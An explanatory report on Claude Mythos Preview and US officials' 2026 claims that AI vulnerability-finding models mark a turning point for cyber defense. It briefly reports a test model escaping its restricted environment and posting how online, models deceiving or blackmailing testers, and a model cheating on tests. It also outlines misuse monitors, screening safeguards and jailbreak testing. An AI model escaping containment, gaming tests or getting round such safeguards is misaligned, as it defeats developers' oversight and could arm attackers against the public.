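# US officials on Claude Mythos as a turning point for cyber defense

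## Claude Mythos Preview and why its release was restricted

Claude Mythos Preview is an artificial intelligence model that the US company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic let only selected organizations use it because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In mid-May 2026, officials from the White House, the Department of Defense and the CIA said the model marked a turning point for cybersecurity and called for government and industry to work more closely together. Others saw it as a single step in a series of improving models and expected many models to match it soon, or thought the claims about it were inflated from the start.

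### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is a free operating system with a strong reputation for security, and it runs firewalls and other network equipment. In 1998 its developers added a standard feature that helps internet connections recover when data is lost in transit. A mistake in their code let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely and repeatedly.

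Security researchers call a flaw unknown to the software's developers a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used the model to find the old OpenBSD zero-day. They put the software and its source code in an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model about a paragraph of instructions, essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the software to test the guess, and wrote up the result. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and worth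 attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but the total is a fairer measure of what it cost to find, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. Finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit are separate skills, and flaws vary widely in what they let an attacker do. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash the machine. Repeated crashes can bring down a company's network, but a crash alone does not give an attacker data or control of the machine.

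The patch was three lines long. In late March, an OpenBSD developer, bluhm (2026), announced in *OpenBSD Errata* that fixes were available for both supported versions and that users could install them with the system's own update tool. Anyone who did so right away was protected about two weeks before Anthropic announced the bug. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, points out that the project filed the patch as a "reliability fix". Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice but still calls the find impressive. That seems fair, since the example is good evidence of how closely the model could search code that experts had reviewed many times, but weaker evidence of danger.

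A patch protects only the machines that have it installed, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can see which lines changed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public catalogue number of a known vulnerability and a pointer to the code that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit without further help. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to write each one. That delay had protected owners who were slow to update.

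### What Anthropic announced on April 7

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that writes software, answers questions and helps with research. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train it for security, and its security skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unaided for long stretches. The same improvements made it better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws. If that account is right, any developer whose models get much better at programming should expect them to get better at attacking software too, and Mythos Preview's advantage would not last.

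Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company described some of these in detail and said the model had found nearly all of that group without human steering. Besides the OpenBSD bug, it described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

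These examples vary in seriousness. Carlini and colleagues rated the FFmpeg flaw below critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the kind of software cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it. The Linux result is the most worrying because the model both discovered the weakness and built a complete attack. It is also worrying that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training reportedly asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

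Outsiders could check little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports, which will let anyone confirm later that it held those documents at the time, but not whether they are any good. Most of the severity ratings for the thousands of flaws came from the model itself. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them and to within one level in 98%. That is a respectable check on a sample, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they were extrapolating from it to the rest.

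### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24. Before that, the company spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems if employees used it widely, a test it had not run on any earlier model. The security findings emerged over the following weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, cites dual use as the reason for holding the model back, because the abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws would also speed up attacks if the model were generally released.

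Anthropic chose to withhold the model. The company said explicitly that this was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about testing for and guarding against catastrophic risks. Under that policy, the system card assesses the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from the listed dangers was still low.

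The release was restricted to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and attackers did. Fuzzers later became a standard defensive tool, and the researchers expect AI models to go the same way, with defenders fixing bugs before new code ships. They are much less confident about the years in between, when attackers might gain more if AI companies release such models carelessly. How much the head start helps will depend on how soon others build a similar model and how fast software owners can make repairs.

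Anthropic also had no way to release the model to everyone while keeping attackers from using it. Its automated monitors covered three categories of possible misuse: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that is sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm, such as developing exploits; and common tasks with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For the chosen partners, Anthropic monitored these uses but did not block them, because defenders needed to do much of the same work. A public version would have to block the first category and most of the second, and Anthropic planned to test such safeguards on a less capable model first.

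### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, to scan their own code and open-source code. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

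Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The credits gave participants free use of the model, which otherwise cost them $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The donations were for the people who would have to deal with the findings. Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

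No government agency was among the named partners. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and was ready to help federal, state and local government assess the risks. It suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be the right place for work on this scale.

On June 2 the program grew by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the new group added industries the first had hardly covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members supply code that a great many other organizations depend on, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people each. Partners had found flaws faster than anyone could verify, report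 and patch them, so Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards against misuse.

### The models that followed

When the officials spoke in mid-May, Mythos Preview was the only model of its class that Anthropic had let anyone outside the company use. On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Claude Mythos 5 went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as comparable to the earlier model or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, was open to the public.

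Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. The design of the public version, Fable 5, partly explains the speed. It was meant to give the public the new model's general abilities but little of its hacking skill. Separate AI systems screen each request, and when they detect one that concerns cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic tuned the screening to be overcautious and accepted that it would catch some harmless requests.

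Outside testers invited by Anthropic to break the screening spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards in all cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

In mid-June the Trump administration placed export controls on both models, citing security concerns, and access stopped. About two weeks later, after the government had relaxed the controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). On August 21 Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more security teams through Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

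Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, on September 1. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. It also began moving the Glasswing members, who had originally joined by invitation, into the program.

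Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 and were still Anthropic's newest models of this class in early December. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, told Help Net Security that the new Mythos had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for vulnerabilities (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). However, the restricted models were no longer far ahead of Anthropic's other models. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for everyday work, on all but one of its own tests of finding vulnerabilities.

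## What US officials said in May 2026 and the case they made

The officials spoke five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at two Washington-area trade events, each hosted by a company that sells security products. They gave short talks or sat on panels, and neither event produced a formal finding or joint statement.

### Two trade events

Rubrik, which sells software that backs up data and restores it after an attack, held its Federal Cyber Resilience Breakfast at the Hotel Washington on Thursday, May 14. According to the agenda from Scoop News Group, the trade publisher behind the event, the three officials appeared in separate sessions. Lorrie King, deputy chief of staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had a ten-minute session on the president's cyber strategy. Paul Lyons, the deputy head of cyber policy at the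 Department of Defense, had a fifteen-minute session with a Rubrik vice president. Nick Polk, who directs the federal cybersecurity branch at the White House Office of Management and Budget, joined a panel on how agencies verify who is using their systems.

Dan Richard, the CIA's associate deputy director for digital innovation, spoke on a panel at a conference in Tysons Corner, Virginia, hosted by Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching vulnerabilities. The panel probably took place on Thursday, May 14. The organizer's agenda, GovExec's *Qualys ROCon Public Sector 2026*, lists it at 10:20 that morning, and GovExec's calendar of events gives the same day. Defense One's *Advanced AI models bring government to ‘reflection point,’ CIA official says* (2026) puts it on a Friday, which would be May 15. If the Thursday date is right, Richard spoke while the breakfast was still going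 on.

The companies that organized the events also published much of the reporting on them. Scoop News Group owns CyberScoop, one of the two outlets that covered Lyons in detail. Frank Konkel, the editor-in-chief of GovExec, wrote the report on Richard's panel, and GovExec lists him among the conference's moderators. That is no reason to doubt the quotations, and two outlets recorded Lyons's main phrases in the same words. But the organizers had chosen the theme of sudden change before anyone spoke. The description of the breakfast in GovEvents' *Rubrik* opens with the claim that federal agencies face "a pivotal moment", and it does not mention Mythos. The Qualys agenda also announced an "inflection point", by which it meant that agencies should replace periodic compliance checks with continuous risk monitoring, which Qualys sells. A later session, led by a Qualys executive, presented Mythos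 as a reason to automate patching.

### Who said what

MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, used the phrase "turning point" to sum up what officials had said at the breakfast, but none of the officials it quoted used it. Lyons called the arrival of models like Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" and said it would bring "revolutionary warfare", as opposed to evolutionary.

The claim of historic change came from the Pentagon. Polk, a White House official, was more careful. He said the government was still working out the full implications of these models, warned that adversaries could eventually use similar ones, and told agencies to keep up their basic defenses. The quoted remarks from King, also at the White House, are about working with industry and do not mention Mythos.

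Richard's phrase was "reflection point". He may have meant "inflection point", the standard expression, but his words also make sense as they stand. Defense One took him to mean that Mythos should bring agencies with sensitive information to such a point, which sounds like a call to stop and think. *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity* (Jamison, 2026), a summary published two days later on the trade site ExecutiveGov, includes both versions. The body of the article quotes the phrase as "reflection point", but according to the bullet points at the top, a CIA official said that Mythos marks "a major cybersecurity inflection point".

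The change of one word turns advice into a claim that could prove false, because an inflection point is the moment when a trend changes course. A call to reflect commits the CIA to much less, and anyone who cites the agency as having declared an inflection point is relying on the summary rather than on Richard's own words.

Some of the strongest statements came from people outside government. Travis Rosiek, Rubrik's chief technology officer for the public sector, said at the breakfast that anyone with internet access and AI would have the tools of a nation state without any training. Access to Mythos Preview was still restricted, so this was at best a forecast.

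The Pentagon's formal position was less dramatic than Lyons's remarks. His superior, Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, had submitted written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on April 21, two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, called AI a "force multiplier" that increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber operations, and said that those who adopt it first will have an advantage. As evidence, she said hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI, and cited Google's report that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Her section on AI does not name Mythos. She described a broad change already under way with many models. Three weeks later, Lyons tied that change to a particular moment.

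### Lyons's argument about warfare

Lyons spoke for a quarter of an hour, but his argument is available only in quotations and has to be pieced together from them. Most of them appear in CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI ‘revolutionary warfare’*.

He first said that models like Mythos would change the department's posture in both attack and defense, and would let it hunt quickly "outside the fence line", in the water, power and computing it depends on. The fence line is the edge of a military base, and to hunt is to search a network for intruders or weaknesses without waiting for an alarm. A base can protect its own network well and still stop working if someone hacks the local electricity company, which the military usually neither owns nor runs. If a model can do some of the searching, the department could check far more of the systems it relies on than its experts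 could alone. An enemy with a similar model could search the same systems for a way in.

In August, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, made the point about speed more bluntly. He said that scouting a target and developing an exploit used to take months or years and now takes minutes and seconds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. He is right that this work has become faster, but his numbers look exaggerated, since Anthropic's own main example was an exploit built overnight.

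Lyons was also optimistic, because American companies were building the most capable models, which gave the United States a strategic advantage. Officials at the breakfast expected adversaries to get similar abilities, so the advantage would be worth most to a government that moved quickly. Lyons admitted that the US government had not got far. The department was still working out what legal authorities it needed and how to use the models in decisions and operations. It was also using Mythos to hunt for vulnerabilities even though it formally treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

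The most contentious part of his case was about attack. Lyons said America's posture in cyberspace had been largely defensive, which he called "a losing strategy", and he wanted the country to dominate "the full spectrum of cyber operations". As in other kinds of conflict, a defender who only repairs the damage leaves the attacker free to try again with little effort or risk, and a model that makes each attempt easier worsens the problem. If the United States disrupts hackers before they reach American networks, or punishes them afterward, they may attempt fewer attacks.

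The administration had already chosen a more offensive cyber policy before Mythos gave it new urgency. The White House published its cyber strategy on March 6, a month before Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) describes a seven-page document that promised to "unleash" private companies, with new incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Sutton had already testified that a purely defensive posture was insufficient. The older posture was also less passive than Lyons's remark suggests. Otto (2026) notes in *Pentagon cyber chief* that the military gained the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity in 2018. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy embraced "defend forward", which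 means confronting hackers close to where they operate.

In *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, Uren (2026) thought the strategy's goals worthwhile but argued that the administration's actions over the previous year had undermined most of them. Uren also questioned whether aggressive attack could make up for lukewarm defense. A model that finds flaws in widely used software makes this question harder to avoid. Breaking into a foreign hacking group's servers may delay that group, but it leaves the flaw in a water company's computers unpatched, and another group can use it.

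Lyons's examples were Venezuela and Iran. He said cyber operations had created favorable conditions for the US troops who seized Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January, and had lowered the risk to them. President Trump attributed the power cuts during the operation to a cyberattack. Otto recalls that experts told CyberScoop that hackers may have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks could explain the outages on their own. The operation took place three months before the Mythos announcement, so even if Lyons was right about what the hackers achieved, it shows that the military could combine cyber and conventional attacks without a model like Mythos.

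In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton*, delivered at a conference on Capitol Hill on July 24, Sutton (2026) described what would make the change revolutionary. She said AI would require new doctrine, a new mix of forces and new tactics, and would change how the military uses its tools, who uses them, and when and where. By that standard, giving the same people a better tool to carry out the same plans would not be a revolution. She compared AI with GPS, the satellite navigation system that the Pentagon began to build in the 1970s because it foresaw a need for precise location in war. GPS did transform warfare, but it was not used in a large war until the Gulf War of 1991. If AI follows that pattern, its effects could look modest for years even if it proves revolutionary.

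By autumn there were signs of change, mostly gradual. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the Army was building teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to run, defend and attack networks. It had begun in April with a handful of roles and had since mapped out a full defensive team. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described an incremental approach in which people still checked all the agents' work. As of early September, the Pentagon had not yet published its first overall cyber strategy since 2023, which was to include a plan for AI. Later that month, Sutton said commanders were asking for far more cyber operations than her forces could supply. This demand is some evidence for Lyons's view that cyber operations have become central to war, though again it has little to do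 with any one model.

Richard made a more modest case. He was "bullish" about the opportunities because these models could help the CIA handle the large amount of data it collects and automate its responses to possible threats. Neither use requires the ability to write exploits, the skill that set Mythos Preview apart. The rest of his argument, like King's and much of Lyons's, was about working with private companies.

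### The fullest outside version of the case

The officials' remarks are too short to give the whole argument. Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had made a much fuller case the week after Anthropic's announcement, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*. The article gives his own views, not the council's. He discloses that he advises a firm that invests in cybersecurity, and he quotes one of its partners.

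He starts with the model's ability to chain exploits. Modern software usually has several layers of protection, so a single flaw may get an attacker only part of the way in, while linking several may let them take over the whole system. Sarosh Nagar, who works on technical projects in the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, told him that Mythos Preview linked flaws with more autonomy than earlier models. The Linux attack that Anthropic described is an example.

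Goldstein's next two reasons concern the targets. Power plants and water systems often run old software. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told Goldstein that an update may stop one part of the system from working with another, and one failure may set off more, so operators leave the software alone for years. Goldstein then argues that AI has added to the advantage attackers already had, since they need to succeed only once against defenders who must stop every attempt. Lucas Nelson, the investor he quotes, adds that discovery is speeding up while repairs still move "at human speed". This is the strongest part of the essay because it explains how a model that finds flaws for both sides could still help attackers more, since defenders gain nothing from knowing about a flaw that nobody can repair.

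Goldstein also expected a scramble for help, because Project Glasswing would at first reach only a tiny share of the world's vulnerable systems and the United States would protect its own interests first, leaving others to struggle. He expected attempts to limit who has these abilities to fail, because AI companies usually reproduce one another's advances within months. Defense One already named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a competing model in its report on Richard's panel. Goldstein also argued that these models would spread because their code often leaks. That argument is weaker, because a model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers set in training, and leaked source code does not by itself include them.

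The last of the six reasons, Goldstein wrote, is that AI companies now both create the danger and hold the means of containing it, while operating beyond the authority of governments. He pointed to the legal battle between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and to tests in which models from several companies had deceived or blackmailed people. The export controls of June soon contradicted part of this argument by showing that the government could stop a company from offering a model. Still, officials had learned of these abilities from the company that built them.

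Goldstein makes some claims in the essay that go beyond his evidence. He writes that the model created "the most potentially destructive cyberweapon in history" by itself and that the capability will probably propagate itself across the internet. Anthropic reported that it had not set out to train hacking skill, and that a test version had escaped a restricted environment and posted details of how it did so online. That is a serious failure of containment, but escaping a test environment is different from spreading from machine to machine. Slow repairs and rival models would be enough to make Mythos Preview important, even without the claim that it will spread itself.

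### Three claims in one phrase

Goldstein's reasons and the officials' remarks contain three separate claims: that AI abilities jumped, that the contest between attackers and defenders changed, and that institutions must change how they work, from deadlines for installing patches to laws on who may conduct an attack. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

The model's abilities could jump without much changing the contest between attackers and defenders. If the head start Anthropic gave defenders works, software might become safer. Attackers may also have already had enough known flaws to choose from and little need for new ones. In that case, a model that finds thousands more would impress experts but make little difference to the number of break-ins.

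Institutions may need to change even if there was no jump. Joe Kelly, who sat on Richard's panel and heads a division of a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, came close to saying so. He said the real danger of a model like Mythos exists "whether you believe the hype or not". He expected it to help unskilled hackers do damage without understanding what they were doing, and he thought Claude Code, Anthropic's widely available programming tool, already did that. If he is right, agencies had reason to speed up their defenses before April, and it matters less whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models.

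Lyons moved from the models to the conduct of war and then to the need for new authorities, as if each point followed from the one before. Polk accepted that the models were advanced but left open what their effects would be, a position that was easier to defend given what anyone knew in May.

### Earlier turning points

People have announced turning points in cybersecurity before. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It showed that code could destroy machinery, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, later said that somebody had crossed the Rubicon. He was right about the capability, but attacks that wreck equipment have stayed rare, partly because each one takes detailed knowledge of a particular plant. Anyone who expected such attacks to become common soon after Stuxnet was wrong, or at least very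 early.

In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company said cybersecurity had reached an inflection point because AI models had become useful for both attack and defense.

Goldstein's essay contains a third case, which he seems not to have noticed. He opens by quoting Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, who said at the end of 2025 that advanced AI systems were discovering large numbers of zero-days for the first time. Goldstein ends by saying that Mythos had now crossed a threshold Bengio had warned was approaching. But in the quoted words, Bengio was describing something that had already happened.

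Three such announcements came in about half a year, and each may have marked a real advance, since AI was improving very fast. But if every large advance counts, "turning point" means only that the newest model is the best so far, and the phrase will be true again of the next one. The claim is worth testing only if it refers to something that was different after April 2026 and would not have been if the earlier trend had continued. For abilities, that means Mythos Preview scoring well above the level predicted from earlier models' progress, in tests that Anthropic did not run. For the contest with attackers, it means a change in how many attacks succeed, how fast or at what cost, beyond what was already happening in 2025. The claim about institutions is harder to pin down because "must change" is a judgment, but one can check whether rules that had worked tolerably well until April 2026 then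 began to fail.

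## The view that Mythos is one of many such models and a gain for defenders

A week before the breakfast, two other senior Pentagon officials described Mythos Preview as good news for defenders and the first of many such models. Katherine Sutton, Lyons's superior, and Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, spoke one after the other at the AI+ Expo in Washington on May 7.

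DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos* reports that Sutton, as an engineer, first thought of the word "success" when she considered Mythos, because American industry had built something so powerful so quickly. She said that security work today mostly means patching problems after the code is written, and she saw a "huge opportunity" in tools that help people write sounder code in the first place. She also wanted to use the models to find existing flaws, and said that repairs that now take days or weeks would have to take minutes or seconds.

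Michael called Mythos "just slightly ahead", according to Breaking Defense's *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*. He expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to release models with the same skill in "the next year or so". He reasoned that when one company finds that coding or security is a good line of business, the others follow, so their models tend to converge. Sutton agreed that no single model was the issue and said something better would exist within six months.

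They argued that the flaws existed before Mythos, and that owners who find them faster can fix them faster. They said AI could also repair the old, badly written software that much of the government runs on. And since rival companies will soon offer the same abilities, they argued, the government has to work out how to secure the country's systems, whoever makes the model. As Michael put it, "The Mythos moment is really a cyber moment."

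### Old flaws and old software

Mythos Preview did not create the flaws it found, and the one in OpenBSD was 27 years old. But a flaw does no harm until somebody finds it, so the age of these flaws doesn't settle whether people are safer now that a machine can find them cheaply.

Michael conceded the main difficulty, saying the bad news was that "you can exploit them faster". He concluded that the whole country, not only the government, had to strengthen its systems. His concession weakens the optimistic case more than he acknowledged, because a model speeds up writing a patch far more than installing it. Sutton's timescale of minutes and seconds is plausible for a cloud company that writes and runs its own software, but much less so for a hospital that has to wait for the maker of its equipment.

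Michael was most hopeful about technical debt, which LSU's *Shaking Pandora’s Box* defines as the accumulated consequences of shortcuts, outdated technology and incomplete documentation. He thought AI that patches code by itself could quickly do what the country should have been doing for 20 years. Sutton was more guarded. She said the department's technical debt and legacy systems were the obstacle to working at machine speed, and said only that upgrades would have to go faster.

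Her version fits better with Hendrycks's warning to Goldstein that updates can break old systems. A model could help by reading undocumented code and writing tests for it, but someone still has to take a working system out of service and accept the risk. On May 12 Michael said the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government. CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps* reports the remark but not how many flaws were patched.

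### Writing secure code from the start

Sutton's point about secure code is the strongest argument for this view. If a model catches a flaw before the software ships, there is no patch for owners to install or for attackers to study. Developers can also search their code before anyone else sees it. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to win in the long run for much the same reason.

The benefit comes slowly because old code stays in use for years. And if a better model arrives every six months, as Sutton forecasts, code that passed inspection in spring will face a stronger attacker by autumn.

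The evidence on this is mixed. The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview examined their code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That suggests repeated checking can leave a stronger model little to find. But Mozilla had also worked with Mythos Preview, and by Grinstead's account Mythos 5.2 still found far more than its predecessor. A web browser is far larger than curl, so perhaps small programs will become hard to attack well before large ones do.

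### Michael's stake in the argument

Michael had reasons to play down Anthropic's lead. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes court-released emails in which Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over those limits. Michael had also publicly called Amodei a liar. He said Mythos was only slightly ahead after the moderator, David Sanger of The New York Times, raised the dispute. If he was right, the Pentagon would be only slightly worse off without Anthropic as a supplier.

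He had sounded less relaxed in March. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reports his account of how defense leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access. By May he was citing that dependence as a reason never to rely on one model again.

He also made the model sound more exceptional when discussing the threat than when discussing its supplier. At a Politico conference on May 12, he said of the ability to find and exploit flaws, "We've never seen this before," but he also called Mythos "the first of many," MeriTalk reports. Both statements can be true if the ability was new and Anthropic's lead was short.

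Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, spoke at the same conference. He agreed that the matter was urgent but drew the opposite conclusion about the company, warning that a long conflict with Anthropic could become a "massive liability" for national security. His warning applies even if every rival catches up within a year, because the government needs the best tools during that year, while defenders still have a head start.

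None of this makes Michael's forecast wrong. Anthropic was on the other side of the dispute and published almost the same timetable.

### What happened to the forecasts

On May 22, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They called Mythos's skill at building exploits a "step-change", a much stronger description than Michael's "slightly ahead", but even a large lead can close quickly.

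However, Michael expected other big American companies to build such models, while Anthropic expected many people to be able to use them. Michael's forecast could come true long before Anthropic's, because a company can build a model and keep it from attackers, as Anthropic did.

Within about three months of Michael's remarks, OpenAI had proved him right about at least one rival. It released GPT-5.5 in April and announced a security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the week of the Expo. Its next model, GPT-5.6, beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than Mythos 5 in an AISI simulation of an attack on a company network. OpenAI also adopted a similar way of releasing its models, keeping GPT-5.6's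 strongest security functions for approved users of its Daybreak program.

Sutton's forecast came true even sooner. Mythos 5 arrived within five weeks and was modestly stronger. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Michael's "slightly ahead" has held up less well, since Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. He also named Google and xAI, and his "year or so" runs until about May 2027.

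### Models anyone can download

Anthropic's forecast depends mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Once such a model is released, its developer can't withdraw it or see how people use it. Michael had said he was thankful that American rather than Chinese companies were ahead, but the open-weight models that came closest to Mythos were Chinese.

Open-weight models were at first well behind the frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI warned that one could not tell from the trend whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

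Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never reached the top level of ExploitBench, where an attacker can run any code. The best models reached that level on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was released in August and came much closer. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% (The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*). On September 29, Anthropic said that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open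 AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. It also reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into one exploit, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

Outside testers rated GLM-5.3 lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates it as comparable, on Epoch AI's combined index, to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Its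 success rate across all runs was therefore at most about 23%, assuming equal numbers of runs per scenario. Mythos Preview had reached 29% on Irregular's test, though the scenarios may have changed in between.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a cheap competitor. Most likely, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into exploits but was weaker at carrying out a whole attack.

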